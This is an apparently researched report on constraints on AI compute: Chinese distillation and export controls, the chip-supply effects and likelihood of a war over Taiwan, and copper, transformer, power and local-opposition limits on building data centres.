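OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers copied from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied doing this for its reasoning model R1, but accepts that the web pages it trained on contained AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that recent Chinese progress depends significantly on such copying, and so doesn't show that the chip controls have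 failed.

The amount of text doesn't settle the dispute. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But in the last stage of training, good examples help far more than ordinary web text. DeepSeek showed this in 2025, when it used a twentieth as many examples (800,000, mostly written with R1) to make several smaller models much better at reasoning.

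Distillation therefore probably explains part of what Chinese models can do, especially in reasoning and programming. V3 needed so little compute per token because of its design, not because of distillation. Distillation also can't put a developer far ahead of the model it copies, and no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index. If American companies blocked the copying and the gap then grew by several months, that would be good evidence that distillation had mattered a lot.

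### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

The gap may be small because the controls work with a delay. Chinese developers trained their models on chips they had bought before each rule took effect, and Huawei used stockpiled memory. These stocks are now ageing or running out. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, forecasts that the shortage will worsen because China's demand for compute is growing exponentially. It opposes selling H200 chips to China, and calculates that three million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

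The other interpretation is that the controls speed up China's independence from US chips. Without the controls, Chinese developers would buy Nvidia's chips and have little reason to tolerate Huawei's software. As more developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the next model easier to train. A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* claimed that Chinese chip companies had already largely overcome the restrictions.

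The estimates of chip and memory output in the table come from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. The model gaps are what each interpretation implies.

| | Controls work with a delay | Controls speed up independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The HBM stockpile is gone and smuggling doesn't replace it. Chinese models fall more than seven months behind. | CXMT nearly doubles its HBM capacity. More developers train on Chinese chips, and the gap stays at four to seven months. |
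| 2028 | Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is still about 1% of Nvidia's. The gap is a year or more. | CXMT has 20 times the HBM capacity it had in 2025. The best Chinese models no longer need American chips, and the gap holds or shrinks. |

Both could be partly right. Huawei could become independent of foreign parts and still make far too few chips, because Nvidia is also growing quickly. For the next two years, a delayed effect seems more likely, since there is little sign that Chinese factories can replace the stockpile in time. Epoch AI's gap grew from three months to four, which fits this but is too small a change to prove much.

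The longer-term outlook is less certain. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. A forum commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* who defends AI 2027's forecasts expects China to be well behind in 2027 but to have a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then China might have its own extreme ultraviolet scanners, and American companies might be short of electricity.

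The controls have also done harm outside AI, since China restricted mineral exports partly in retaliation, and they may affect the risk of a war over Taiwan. But they have probably not slowed AI much worldwide, because as long as memory and packaging are scarce, TSMC and its suppliers can sell to American companies whatever they can't sell to China. A forecast of when AI will reach some level therefore needs only a small correction for these rules, unless the forecaster assumes that a Chinese company will get there first.

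## Taiwan's chip factories and the risk of war

A war over Taiwan would damage the supply of AI chips far more than the loss of Qatar's helium did. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the rest of the world could replace only a small part of the lost AI chips for at least a year or two.

### What Taiwan makes

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced processors range from 62% to 92%. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives the higher figure but takes it from research published in 2021. Bloomberg Economics based the lower one on factory capacity in 2024. New factories elsewhere and different definitions of "advanced" probably explain the gap. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the kinds of wafer used in AI chips in 2025 at about 90%, and nearly all of TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan. Most AI chips are made with versions of a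 single TSMC process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that only two or three plants can run that process.

TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, which AI companies would find harder to replace than its processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2–3.5 million advanced processor wafers for 2025's chips, and that the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 12% of them, or roughly 400,000. TSMC's competitors made about a tenth of the total, or 335,000. If TSMC's production were lost, AI companies could in principle replace over 80% of their processors by outbidding every maker of phones and PCs for the competitors' wafers. They couldn't replace packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) this way, because the four designers already used over 90%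 of both in 2025.

Processors will also become harder to replace. Epoch AI expects AI to need a larger share of advanced wafers as Nvidia and others move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

### What other countries could supply

TSMC's factory in Arizona has made processors for Nvidia since 2025, but these chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. If war broke out in 2026 or 2027, the Arizona factory could therefore produce processors that hardly anyone could turn into finished AI chips. TSMC plans eight to twelve facilities in the United States, including packaging plants (Wccftech, *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*), but the specialised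 suppliers around them could take years to build up.

South Korea could keep making most of the world's HBM as long as its ports stayed open. Samsung also makes advanced processors and does some packaging, but it has little capacity to spare. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is already 110–120% of what all factories can make. Nvidia would have to take Samsung's capacity from other customers and redesign its chips for Samsung's process, and a redesign usually takes more than a year. Intel could help in the same way, after the same delay.

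Japan makes hardly any leading-edge processors. Its main contribution would be the wafers, chemicals and tools that the other factories need.

Developers could also fall back on older kinds of chip. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on them might cost up to 20 times as much. It is reasonable to assume that a war in the next year or so would cut the supply of new AI chips by about 90%, mainly because of packaging.

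### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could cut off Taiwan without invading it. In a quarantine, it would declare that ships and aircraft going to Taiwan must pass Chinese customs, and its coastguard would stop only some of them. In a blockade, its forces would try to stop nearly all of them. An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes and include a blockade.

During a quarantine of Taiwan, China could let food and fuel through but hold up AI chips, then demand concessions for releasing them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, suggests that the United States might agree to loosen its export controls or even give China access to TSMC's technology. Chip production would hardly fall in that case, but more of the chips would go to China.

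A blockade would leave the factories standing but cut off the fuel and chemicals they import. Bloomberg Economics expects that manufacturers would use up their chip stocks within weeks. Once the blockade ended, the factories might need months to resume exports.

An invasion might destroy the chip factories or shut them down. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, so even accurate missiles could damage the factories. Cyberattacks could also cut off their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under attack.

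Bloomberg Economics considers both an invasion and a full blockade unlikely for now. It thinks the most likely of its five scenarios is a further rise in tension without a major crisis. The forum post *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* rates a blockade significantly more likely than an invasion.

### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. The table shows the fall in each economy's output.

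| First-year loss of GDP | Higher tension | Year-long blockade | US–China war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | – | 12.5% | 40% |
| South Korea | – | – | 23% |
| China | 0.6% | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 0.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| World | 0.2% | 5.3% | 9.6% |

The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. For the other countries, the economists start with the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, which would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. In a war, they assume that China also stops exporting chips, and that shipping problems and a lack of Taiwanese materials hold back factories elsewhere. They assume that manufacturers' output falls in line with the supply of chips. Production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60% in a blockade and, outside China, by 75% in a war. They use input-output tables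 to estimate the effect on suppliers, such as the metal producers that sell to carmakers.

The second part of the model covers trade. US–China trade stops completely in a war, while in a blockade each country puts 50% tariffs on the other's goods. If an industry loses both its chips and its export customers, the model counts only the larger loss, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. The third part is a shock to financial markets, which in the war scenario is about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

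The estimates depend most on the assumption that output falls in line with chip supply. Stockpiles would make the loss smaller, but if every factory that uses chips had to stop, the loss to the world from a war would exceed 15%. To make the scenarios comparable, the estimates also assume that the crisis lasts a year, although the economists think a war of a few months is plausible and a blockade would probably end much sooner. On the other hand, the estimates leave out the bans on minerals and magnets that China would probably impose, and their financial shock may be too small for a stock market that depends heavily on AI.

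AI would lose a larger share of its chips than the rest of the economy would. The 62% figure covers capacity for all advanced logic chips, including those for phones and PCs, and leaves out TSMC's share of packaging. A recession would also leave companies with less money for data centres.

### How likely a war is

Many forecasts focus on 2027 because Xi Jinping has told China's military to be able to take Taiwan by then, though that doesn't mean he plans to attack that year. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 1 October 2026) reports that American officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the military. China also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election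 brings in a friendlier government. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, the officials expect the risk to rise. In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) argues that the 2027 date has caused unnecessary panic.

Forecasting sites have given higher odds than the officials' view would suggest, but the figures below are older.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Probability |
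|---|---|---|
| Invasion by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | between mid-2025 and mid-2026 | 22% |
| Invasion before 2030 (Manifold) | between mid-2025 and mid-2026 | 37% |
| Some Chinese military action by 2035 (Metaculus) | 2025 | 20–50% |
| US military response if China invades (Metaculus) | 2025 | 65% |

*Taiwan war timelines* quotes the Manifold odds, and *The Latent Military Realities* quotes those from Metaculus. If the risk were the same every year, Manifold's odds would imply about 11% a year from the start of 2026, and Metaculus's only 2–7%. This is odd, because Metaculus's question covers more kinds of attack. *Taiwan war timelines* describes Manifold's 22% as a bit high, and the officials' assessment makes it look like a larger overestimate. But that assessment concerns invasion, and China could begin a quarantine with much less preparation.

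### A war that starts for other reasons

The main criticism in *Taiwan war timelines* is that AI forecasters mostly imagine a war caused by competition over AI. In AI 2027, for example, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because American companies have so much more compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But China wanted to take control of Taiwan long before large AI models existed. It could attack because of an election, a declaration of independence or Xi's wish to settle the question in his lifetime, even if no Chinese leader expected superhuman AI.

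According to the post, forecasters may leave such a war out of a model, but they should say so clearly and estimate the probability of a war if it is significant. The post also recommends separate forecasts of what would happen to AI after a war began.

This complaint matters less now that the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. When the post appeared, some of the project's forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s, which left much more time for a war to start first. At a constant risk of 2–11% a year, the chance of a war would be 10–44% over five years and 18–69% over ten.

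### How long recovery would take

*Taiwan war timelines* cites two very different estimates of how long a recovery would take. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from 2022, is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

If Taiwan's factories are destroyed, a competitor might match TSMC's technology in 20 months, but matching its output looks likely to take longer. If the rest of the world can package only a tenth as many AI chips, its capacity has to grow tenfold. To do that in 20 months, it would have to quadruple every year. TSMC raised its own packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about three years. New factories for leading-edge processors take four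 to five years.

Twenty months is more plausible for a blockade. That allows a year without exports and eight more months for undamaged factories to restart and clear the backlog.

The 15-year estimate looks too pessimistic. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the rest of the world would keep 38% of the capacity for advanced logic chips and 69% of the capacity for less advanced ones. It expects about a quarter of advanced electronics production outside China to continue even in a war. The 15-year estimate also predates TSMC's Arizona factory.

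A lack of money is unlikely to prevent a recovery. According to Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, TSMC invested $41 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026. Ten years of investment at the 2026 rate would total about $540 billion, while AI companies may spend $1 trillion on chips and data centres in 2027 alone.

Machines and engineers would be harder to replace. Yadav and Reason estimate that TSMC owns half of the machines that ASML has made for printing advanced chips. If a war destroyed them, ASML would have to build that many again. Taiwan might damage some of the machines itself to stop China from using them, for instance by contaminating their mirrors. Yadav and Reason think this is more credible than a threat to blow up the factories, but they expect Taiwan to wait until it was close to defeat.

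Taiwan couldn't evacuate all of TSMC's employees, who number about 73,000, but it might get a small number of essential engineers to Japan or South Korea. That could help factories there expand sooner, but it would delay the recovery in Taiwan, especially if the engineers decided not to return. A recovery could take 15 years if the world lost the machines and the engineers, and the fighting also stopped factories in South Korea and Japan.

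### How much compute the world would lose

Suppose the world's compute triples every year and a war cuts additions by 90% for 20 months. Without the war, compute would grow to 3^(20/12), or about 6.2 times its starting level, an increase of 5.2 times that level. With the war, only a tenth of that increase happens, so compute reaches about 1.5 times its starting level, which normal growth would have reached in less than five months. If compute then resumes tripling every year, it reaches every later level about 15 months late.

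For a cut c (0.9 in this example) that lasts T months, the formulas are:

compute at the end = 1 + (1 − c) × (3^(T/12) − 1)

delay in months = T − 12 × ln(compute at the end) / ln 3

The table gives the delay in months for other assumptions.

| Length of the cut | 50% cut | 75% cut | 90% cut | 90% cut, no growth elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
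| 20 months | 6 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| 36 months | 7 | 14 | 22 | 33 |
| 60 months | 8 | 15 | 25 | 55 |

In the first three columns of results, the factories that are still running expand as fast as the whole industry would have without a war. This assumption makes little difference in a short war, but over five years even a tenth of normal additions adds up to a large amount of compute. In the last column, their output stays at a tenth of the pre-war level. The results of a long war would probably fall between the two 90% columns, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American factories would expand, but not threefold every year.

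The assumption that growth resumes immediately is optimistic. For the world's compute to triple in the year after a 20-month war, factories would have to produce more than four times as much compute as in the year before the war. If they restarted at their pre-war output and grew from there, the delay would rise from 15 months towards 20. In the best case, output would return at once to where it would have been without the war, and after a year the world would be only about three months behind.

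*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, gives a reason to doubt the best case. It assumes that new factories and tools normally take about two years to build, and that expanding compute faster than this allows is much more expensive. The extra cost rises with the fourth power of the pace, so doubling the pace multiplies it by 16.

Chips already in data centres would keep working through a war, since they need electricity and some spare parts but no new processors from Taiwan. *An International Agreement* says AI chips typically last only a few years, but most of the world's chips are new. When compute triples every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If every chip lasted four years, only about 8% of the starting compute would wear out during a 20-month war, and the total would still reach 1.4 times its starting level. Companies often replace chips because better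 ones are available, so they could also keep old ones longer. Over 15 years without replacements, though, nearly all of today's chips would fail.

The largest AI companies could make up for part of the loss by taking over chips that other companies use. How much AI would be delayed depends on how far better methods can replace the lost compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can do.

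### How belief in superintelligence affects the risk of war

The expectation of very powerful AI could make a war more likely. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, attacking Taiwan might help them achieve unification and slow American AI at the same time. Chinese leaders would also have a reason to act soon, because an attack would do less damage to American AI once TSMC's factories in Arizona could operate without Taiwan.

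Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that China could stop Taiwan's chip production without invading, by destroying TSMC's factories with missiles. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, destroying the factories would be China's best strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive lead.

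A decisive Chinese lead seems unlikely within the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for 2026 have about 26 times the total computing power of Huawei's, so Nvidia would have to lose more than 96% of its output for Huawei to overtake it. American companies would also keep the chips they already have. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need about seven years to make as much compute as Google alone owned at the end of 2025. A war would probably also end legal sales of American chips to China and make smuggling harder. But Chinese leaders who only wanted to narrow the gap could still see an attack as worthwhile.

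Taiwan's factories may also discourage war. The oldest argument for this is the "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack because its own industry needs Taiwanese chips. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, considers this a weak deterrent, because Chinese leaders may accept enormous economic losses if they think force is the only way to achieve unification. It also doubts that China would invade to capture the factories, because they couldn't run for long without machines, parts and materials from the United States and its allies. This is a good argument against trying to seize TSMC, but not against an attack meant to destroy it.

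The belief that superintelligence is near could also be a reason to negotiate. In *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025), superintelligent AI eventually persuades most countries, including China, to adopt new forms of government, so Taiwan's democracy no longer threatens the Chinese government's legitimacy. Leaders who expected this would have less reason to fight over Taiwan now. The blog post describes the scenario as probably too optimistic and gives a 25% chance of a negotiated agreement without casualties.

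AI 2027 contains a version of the argument for an attack, but China's real leaders may not think like the ones in its scenario. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi believes human-level AI is near, and they expect political concerns to matter more to him than AI. China's weak economy and doubts about its military also discourage an attack.

The two sets of arguments lead to different policies. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building more chip factories outside Taiwan, which would reduce the damage from a war. Stratechery argues that the United States should sell Nvidia chips to China and let Chinese companies use TSMC, so that China would also suffer if the factories were destroyed. These changes would weaken the export controls that help keep China's share of the world's compute small. Defense Priorities also supports building factories elsewhere, but warns that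 a further American military build-up could convince China that its chances are getting worse and that it should attack sooner.

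## Copper, transformers and sites for data centres

AI chips need a building to house them and electricity to run them. A large data centre needs tens of thousands of tons of copper, equipment made to order, and permission from the people who live nearby. The equipment is scarce mainly because demand has grown quickly. Most of the political opposition comes from local voters rather than foreign governments.

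### What a one-gigawatt site needs

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) gave the typical size of a new data centre as 20 megawatts. Quartz (2026) reported that five AI data centres of at least one gigawatt, 50 times that size, were due to open in 2026. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| | Amount for one gigawatt | Usual wait | Main producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 20,000–47,000 tons | 10–15 years for a new mine | Chile, Congo and Peru (mining), China (refining) |
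| Large transformers | for example, four of 300 megawatts and a spare | about 2.5 years in the US, 3–5 for the biggest | China, South Korea, Japan, Germany |
| Gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | 1.3–1.7 gigawatts | 3–4 years | United States, Germany, Japan |
| Batteries | enough to smooth swings of over 500 megawatts | – | China |
| Grid connection | 1 gigawatt | about 4 years in the US | local grid operator |
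| Site and building | one large campus | 1–2 years to build | local |

The transformer figures come from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, which also reports that some makers of switchgear, the equipment that isolates faults, have sold nearly everything they can make through 2028. The figure for turbine waits is less certain because it comes from Enki AI's *Grid Component Shortages*, a vendor's page that also mentions waits of up to seven years. But Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* confirms that Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, two of the largest turbine makers, have backlogs of several years.

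Data centres need transformers because power lines carry electricity at very high voltages, which wastes less of it as heat, while chips run at about one volt. A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll and heat so that its crystals line up. This alignment lets the core reverse its magnetism 100 or 120 times a second with little energy loss. Few mills can make this steel, and only one company does so in the United States. Buyers often wait years for both the steel and transformers because demand has outgrown supply, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026).

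Data-centre owners can afford to outbid other buyers for electrical equipment. It may be less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, yet one missing part can hold up the whole project. An analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted by Tom's Hardware, says the big cloud companies are already outbidding grid suppliers for transformers. But an owner who outbids a utility for transformers may still need that utility to build a substation.

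### How much of the world's copper AI would use

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that an AI training centre outside China contains 39 tons of copper per megawatt. It expects the world to add up to 30 gigawatts of data centres a year until 2030. If they all used that much copper, they would need:

39 tons per megawatt × 30,000 megawatts = 1.17 million tons a year

This is about 5% of the 23 million tons of copper mined worldwide. Other estimates imply lower shares. The property company JLL projects nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centres between 2026 and 2030, or about 20 a year, according to ITPro's *AI's future rests on copper*. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centres, copper and the power paradox* puts copper use at around 20 tons per megawatt. Fastmarkets traces a widely quoted figure of 27 tons to estimates from 2009, long before the AI boom, for a single Microsoft data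 centre in Chicago.

| Estimate | Tons per megawatt | Share of mine output at 20 GW a year | Share at 30 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | 20 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Microsoft's Chicago site | 27 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| S&P Global, AI training outside China | 39 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| S&P Global, AI training in China | 47 | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Backup equipment explains some of the differences in copper use. Chinese operators often install two of everything in the power supply, while operators elsewhere usually keep one spare of each main component. Cryptocurrency mines can tolerate outages, so they have no backup and use only 21 tons of copper per megawatt.

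Design changes could also reduce the amount of copper data centres need. Optical fibre is replacing copper in the cables between racks of servers, which could save 4–5 tons of copper per megawatt. In *Column: AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, the Reuters columnist Andy Home describes Nvidia's plan to supply racks at 800 volts. This would let a wire of the same thickness carry 157% more power, so delivering the same power would take about 60% less copper.

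Estimates of copper demand differ most because some include the grid and others don't. Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day* describes a model from the Payne Institute, a research group at the Colorado School of Mines, in which power lines and other grid equipment take 64% of the copper. The total is about 2.8 times what the data centres use alone. Applied to S&P Global's figures of 39 tons per megawatt and 30 gigawatts a year, this ratio would raise the share of mine output from 5% to 14%. S&P Global expects the power plants and lines that serve data centres to need much less, about a million tons a year by 2040. It points out that most large sites connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, which use more aluminium than copper.

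Even 14% would probably make copper more expensive rather than stop companies from building data centres. At $13,000 a ton, the 39,000 tons of copper in a one-gigawatt site would cost about $500 million, out of tens of billions for the whole site. Doubling the price would hurt makers of air conditioners and house wiring much more than companies building data centres.

Data centres and their power supply account for only a tenth of the growth in copper demand that S&P Global projects. It expects world demand to grow from 28 million tons in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, leaving a shortfall of 10 million tons unless supply expands. Mining companies including BHP and Rio Tinto supported S&P Global's study, and they benefit if investors expect copper to be scarce.

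Copper would limit mass robot production less than magnets would. A billion humanoid robots, each containing 4–8 kg of copper, would require two to four months of world copper mine production, compared with about ten years of world magnet production.

### Equipment shortages or slow permission

Researchers disagree about whether materials will hold data centres back. Amoah, Brown and colleagues argued in *AI’s Hidden Mineral Crisis* (July 2026) that the next bottleneck would be power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity rather than chips. They drew on the Payne Institute's model, which they had described in *Mineral demand from AI data centers* (June 2026). The model estimates how much of 20 materials each data centre component needs, and projects the total to 2035. Copper makes up over 80% of the weight, but the greatest supply risks are in processing particular materials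 into a usable form.

Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026), in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*, point out that the rush to buy gas turbines increases American dependence on Chinese yttrium. Turbine makers use yttrium in the ceramic coatings that protect the blades from heat, and China has required export licences for it since April 2025. A turbine needs very little yttrium, but a manufacturer can't leave the coating out.

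Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* concludes that shortages of critical minerals will not hinder new data centres. It assumes that the world's capacity doubles to 240 gigawatts by 2030, and finds that this growth would use 10% or less of a year's world production of nearly all the materials needed. A gigawatt of data centres needs about 30 tons of silicon, compared with 5,500 for a gigawatt of solar panels. Lux Research expects delays to come from slow grid connections and local opposition instead.

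Neither assessment expects the world to run out of ore, and both expect the worst delays outside the server room. They differ partly because Lux Research counted only the minerals in computer hardware and left out most of the electrical equipment, so it didn't test whether a lack of electrical steel could delay a project. If a transformer arrived two years late, the Payne Institute would call this an equipment shortage, while Lux Research would probably call it a slow grid connection.

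Building more factories can end a transformer shortage, but it can't speed up permits or overcome a town's opposition to a data centre. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* finds that changes to permits, grid connections and the use of existing power lines could free a good deal of power by 2030. If so, part of the delay comes from administration rather than a lack of equipment.

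### Power plants built on site

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* explains that AI companies put speed first because they fear falling behind competitors. Most of these plants would burn natural gas.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be roughly 15–27% of the data-centre capacity JLL projects the world will add. But satellite images showed that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects.

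On-site power is also expensive. A data centre can't rely on the grid when a turbine fails, and the power its AI servers draw can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. They also use batteries to smooth the swings. On-site power may not be faster, either. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the wait for a turbine is three to four years, which is hardly shorter than the average wait for a grid connection.

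Many announced data centres will therefore open late or not at all. Digital Watch, citing Bloomberg, reported that about 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity was due to open in the United States in 2026, but that only about a third of it was under construction. In *The $750 billion buildout* (2026), Rystad Energy expects companies to build less than half of the capacity they have announced worldwide.

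The leading AI companies have done better than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies with enough money can buy equipment early, pay more for it and choose the places with the most available power. Delays probably affect smaller developers more, so a long list of cancelled projects doesn't necessarily mean the most advanced AI models are late.

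### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres (CNBC's count, cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere, voters banned new data centres or halted planned ones (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Overall, 77% of voters opposed data centres. Citizens rather than officials had proposed more than half of the measures.

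Opponents of data centres complain mainly about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* estimates that data centres caused about half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025. The concern about bills is reasonable where power is already scarce, because the utility has to pay for new plants and lines, and other customers may share the cost. But a data centre can lower bills if the grid has spare capacity, because it shares the cost of the existing grid.

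On-site power can solve one of the problems that Lux Research identified, the wait for grid power, but worsen the other, local opposition. Mahoney traces much of the national movement against data centres to Memphis, where residents objected to pollution from xAI's data centre. The company had brought in gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid.

A ban in one town doesn't stop AI, because the developer can look for another, but moving takes time, and a developer who has to apply for a new grid connection could lose several years. State limits would matter much more, especially in Texas. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that developers plan about 100 gigawatts of data centres there, more than in Virginia and Utah combined. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect, called during the campaign for a moratorium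 until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, elected to the US Senate, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that may cost Texas $3.3 billion.

A Texas moratorium could noticeably slow the construction of data centres worldwide. In 2025 the state's main grid operator forecast 33 gigawatts of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency by 2031, or about 5.5 a year. That is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 20–30 gigawatts the world is expected to add each year. Developers would move some of those projects elsewhere, so the loss would be smaller. The moratorium Hinojosa proposed was also temporary, and winning an election doesn't guarantee that the legislature will agree to it.

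Ireland is an example of how such a limit can end. Data centres' share of its electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres for about four years. It now accepts them again, but developers must provide generators or batteries that can supply as much power as the maximum they request from the grid, which raises the cost of building.

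### Data centres in the Gulf

Companies that can't find enough power at home can build abroad. Gulf governments offer land, cheap electricity and partnerships with large cloud companies. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. Cooling takes more electricity in the Gulf's hot climate, but a local ballot measure is unlikely to stop construction.

The 2026 war with Iran showed the disadvantage of building in the Gulf. In April the IEA reported that data centres had become targets in conflict zones, and suggested that the war could affect where companies build them. A developer who moves from Ohio to the Gulf faces less opposition from voters but a higher risk of drone attacks. Data centres are hard to protect because they are large, easy to find and impossible to move.

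Losing one site would be a disaster for its owner but a small loss for the world. At its expected 2026 production rate, Nvidia could replace the roughly 700,000 H100s in a one-gigawatt site with about 11 days' output. Newer chips do more with the same power, so replacing a site full of them might take several weeks' output. Losing several Gulf sites at once would be more serious, particularly if one AI company relied on them all.

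### The 40% limit forecast in 2023

In 2023, Pilz and Heim predicted that the world's data-centre capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even if demand for AI exploded. They measured capacity by the industry's total power use, about 45 gigawatts at the time. They expected builders to run short of grid power and suitable sites. They also pointed out that a data centre needs many specialised parts, and a delay in any of them can hold it up, as happened during the pandemic.

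By this measure, the forecast has held so far. Estimates of total capacity differ because some count the power data centres could draw and others the power they use, but the growth rate is below 40% in each source's own figures.

| Source | Period | Growth in power per year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | 2022–2025 | 15% |
| Rystad Energy | 2023–2025 | 22% |
| Gartner | 2025–2026, forecast | 27% |

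The last row comes from the research company Gartner (2026), which expects data centres' power demand to rise from 104 to 132 gigawatts.

AI compute grew much faster, tripling in 2025. This is consistent with the forecast because chips are becoming more efficient and AI uses only part of the industry's power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware does about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, so tripling compute in a year takes about 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.1 times as much power. The IEA's satellite tracking shows a similar rate. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to more than doubling each year.

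If AI used 20% of the industry's power at the start of a year and then needed 2.1 times as much, the total would grow by only 22%, assuming that other uses stayed the same:

growth of the total = 20% × (2.1 − 1) = 22%

The limit therefore never applied to AI compute, and a forecaster who assumed it did would have been badly wrong. The forecast also hasn't been tested very severely, because demand surged for AI but not for most of what data centres do. Pilz and Heim correctly expected that a shortage of chips might hold back compute before a shortage of power did.

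On-site generators explain little of the growth so far because most of the projects are still at an early stage. They could matter more later, since they let developers avoid the shortage of grid power that was one reason for the 40% limit. But turbines are scarce too, so developers who build their own generators have to wait for turbines instead of grid power.

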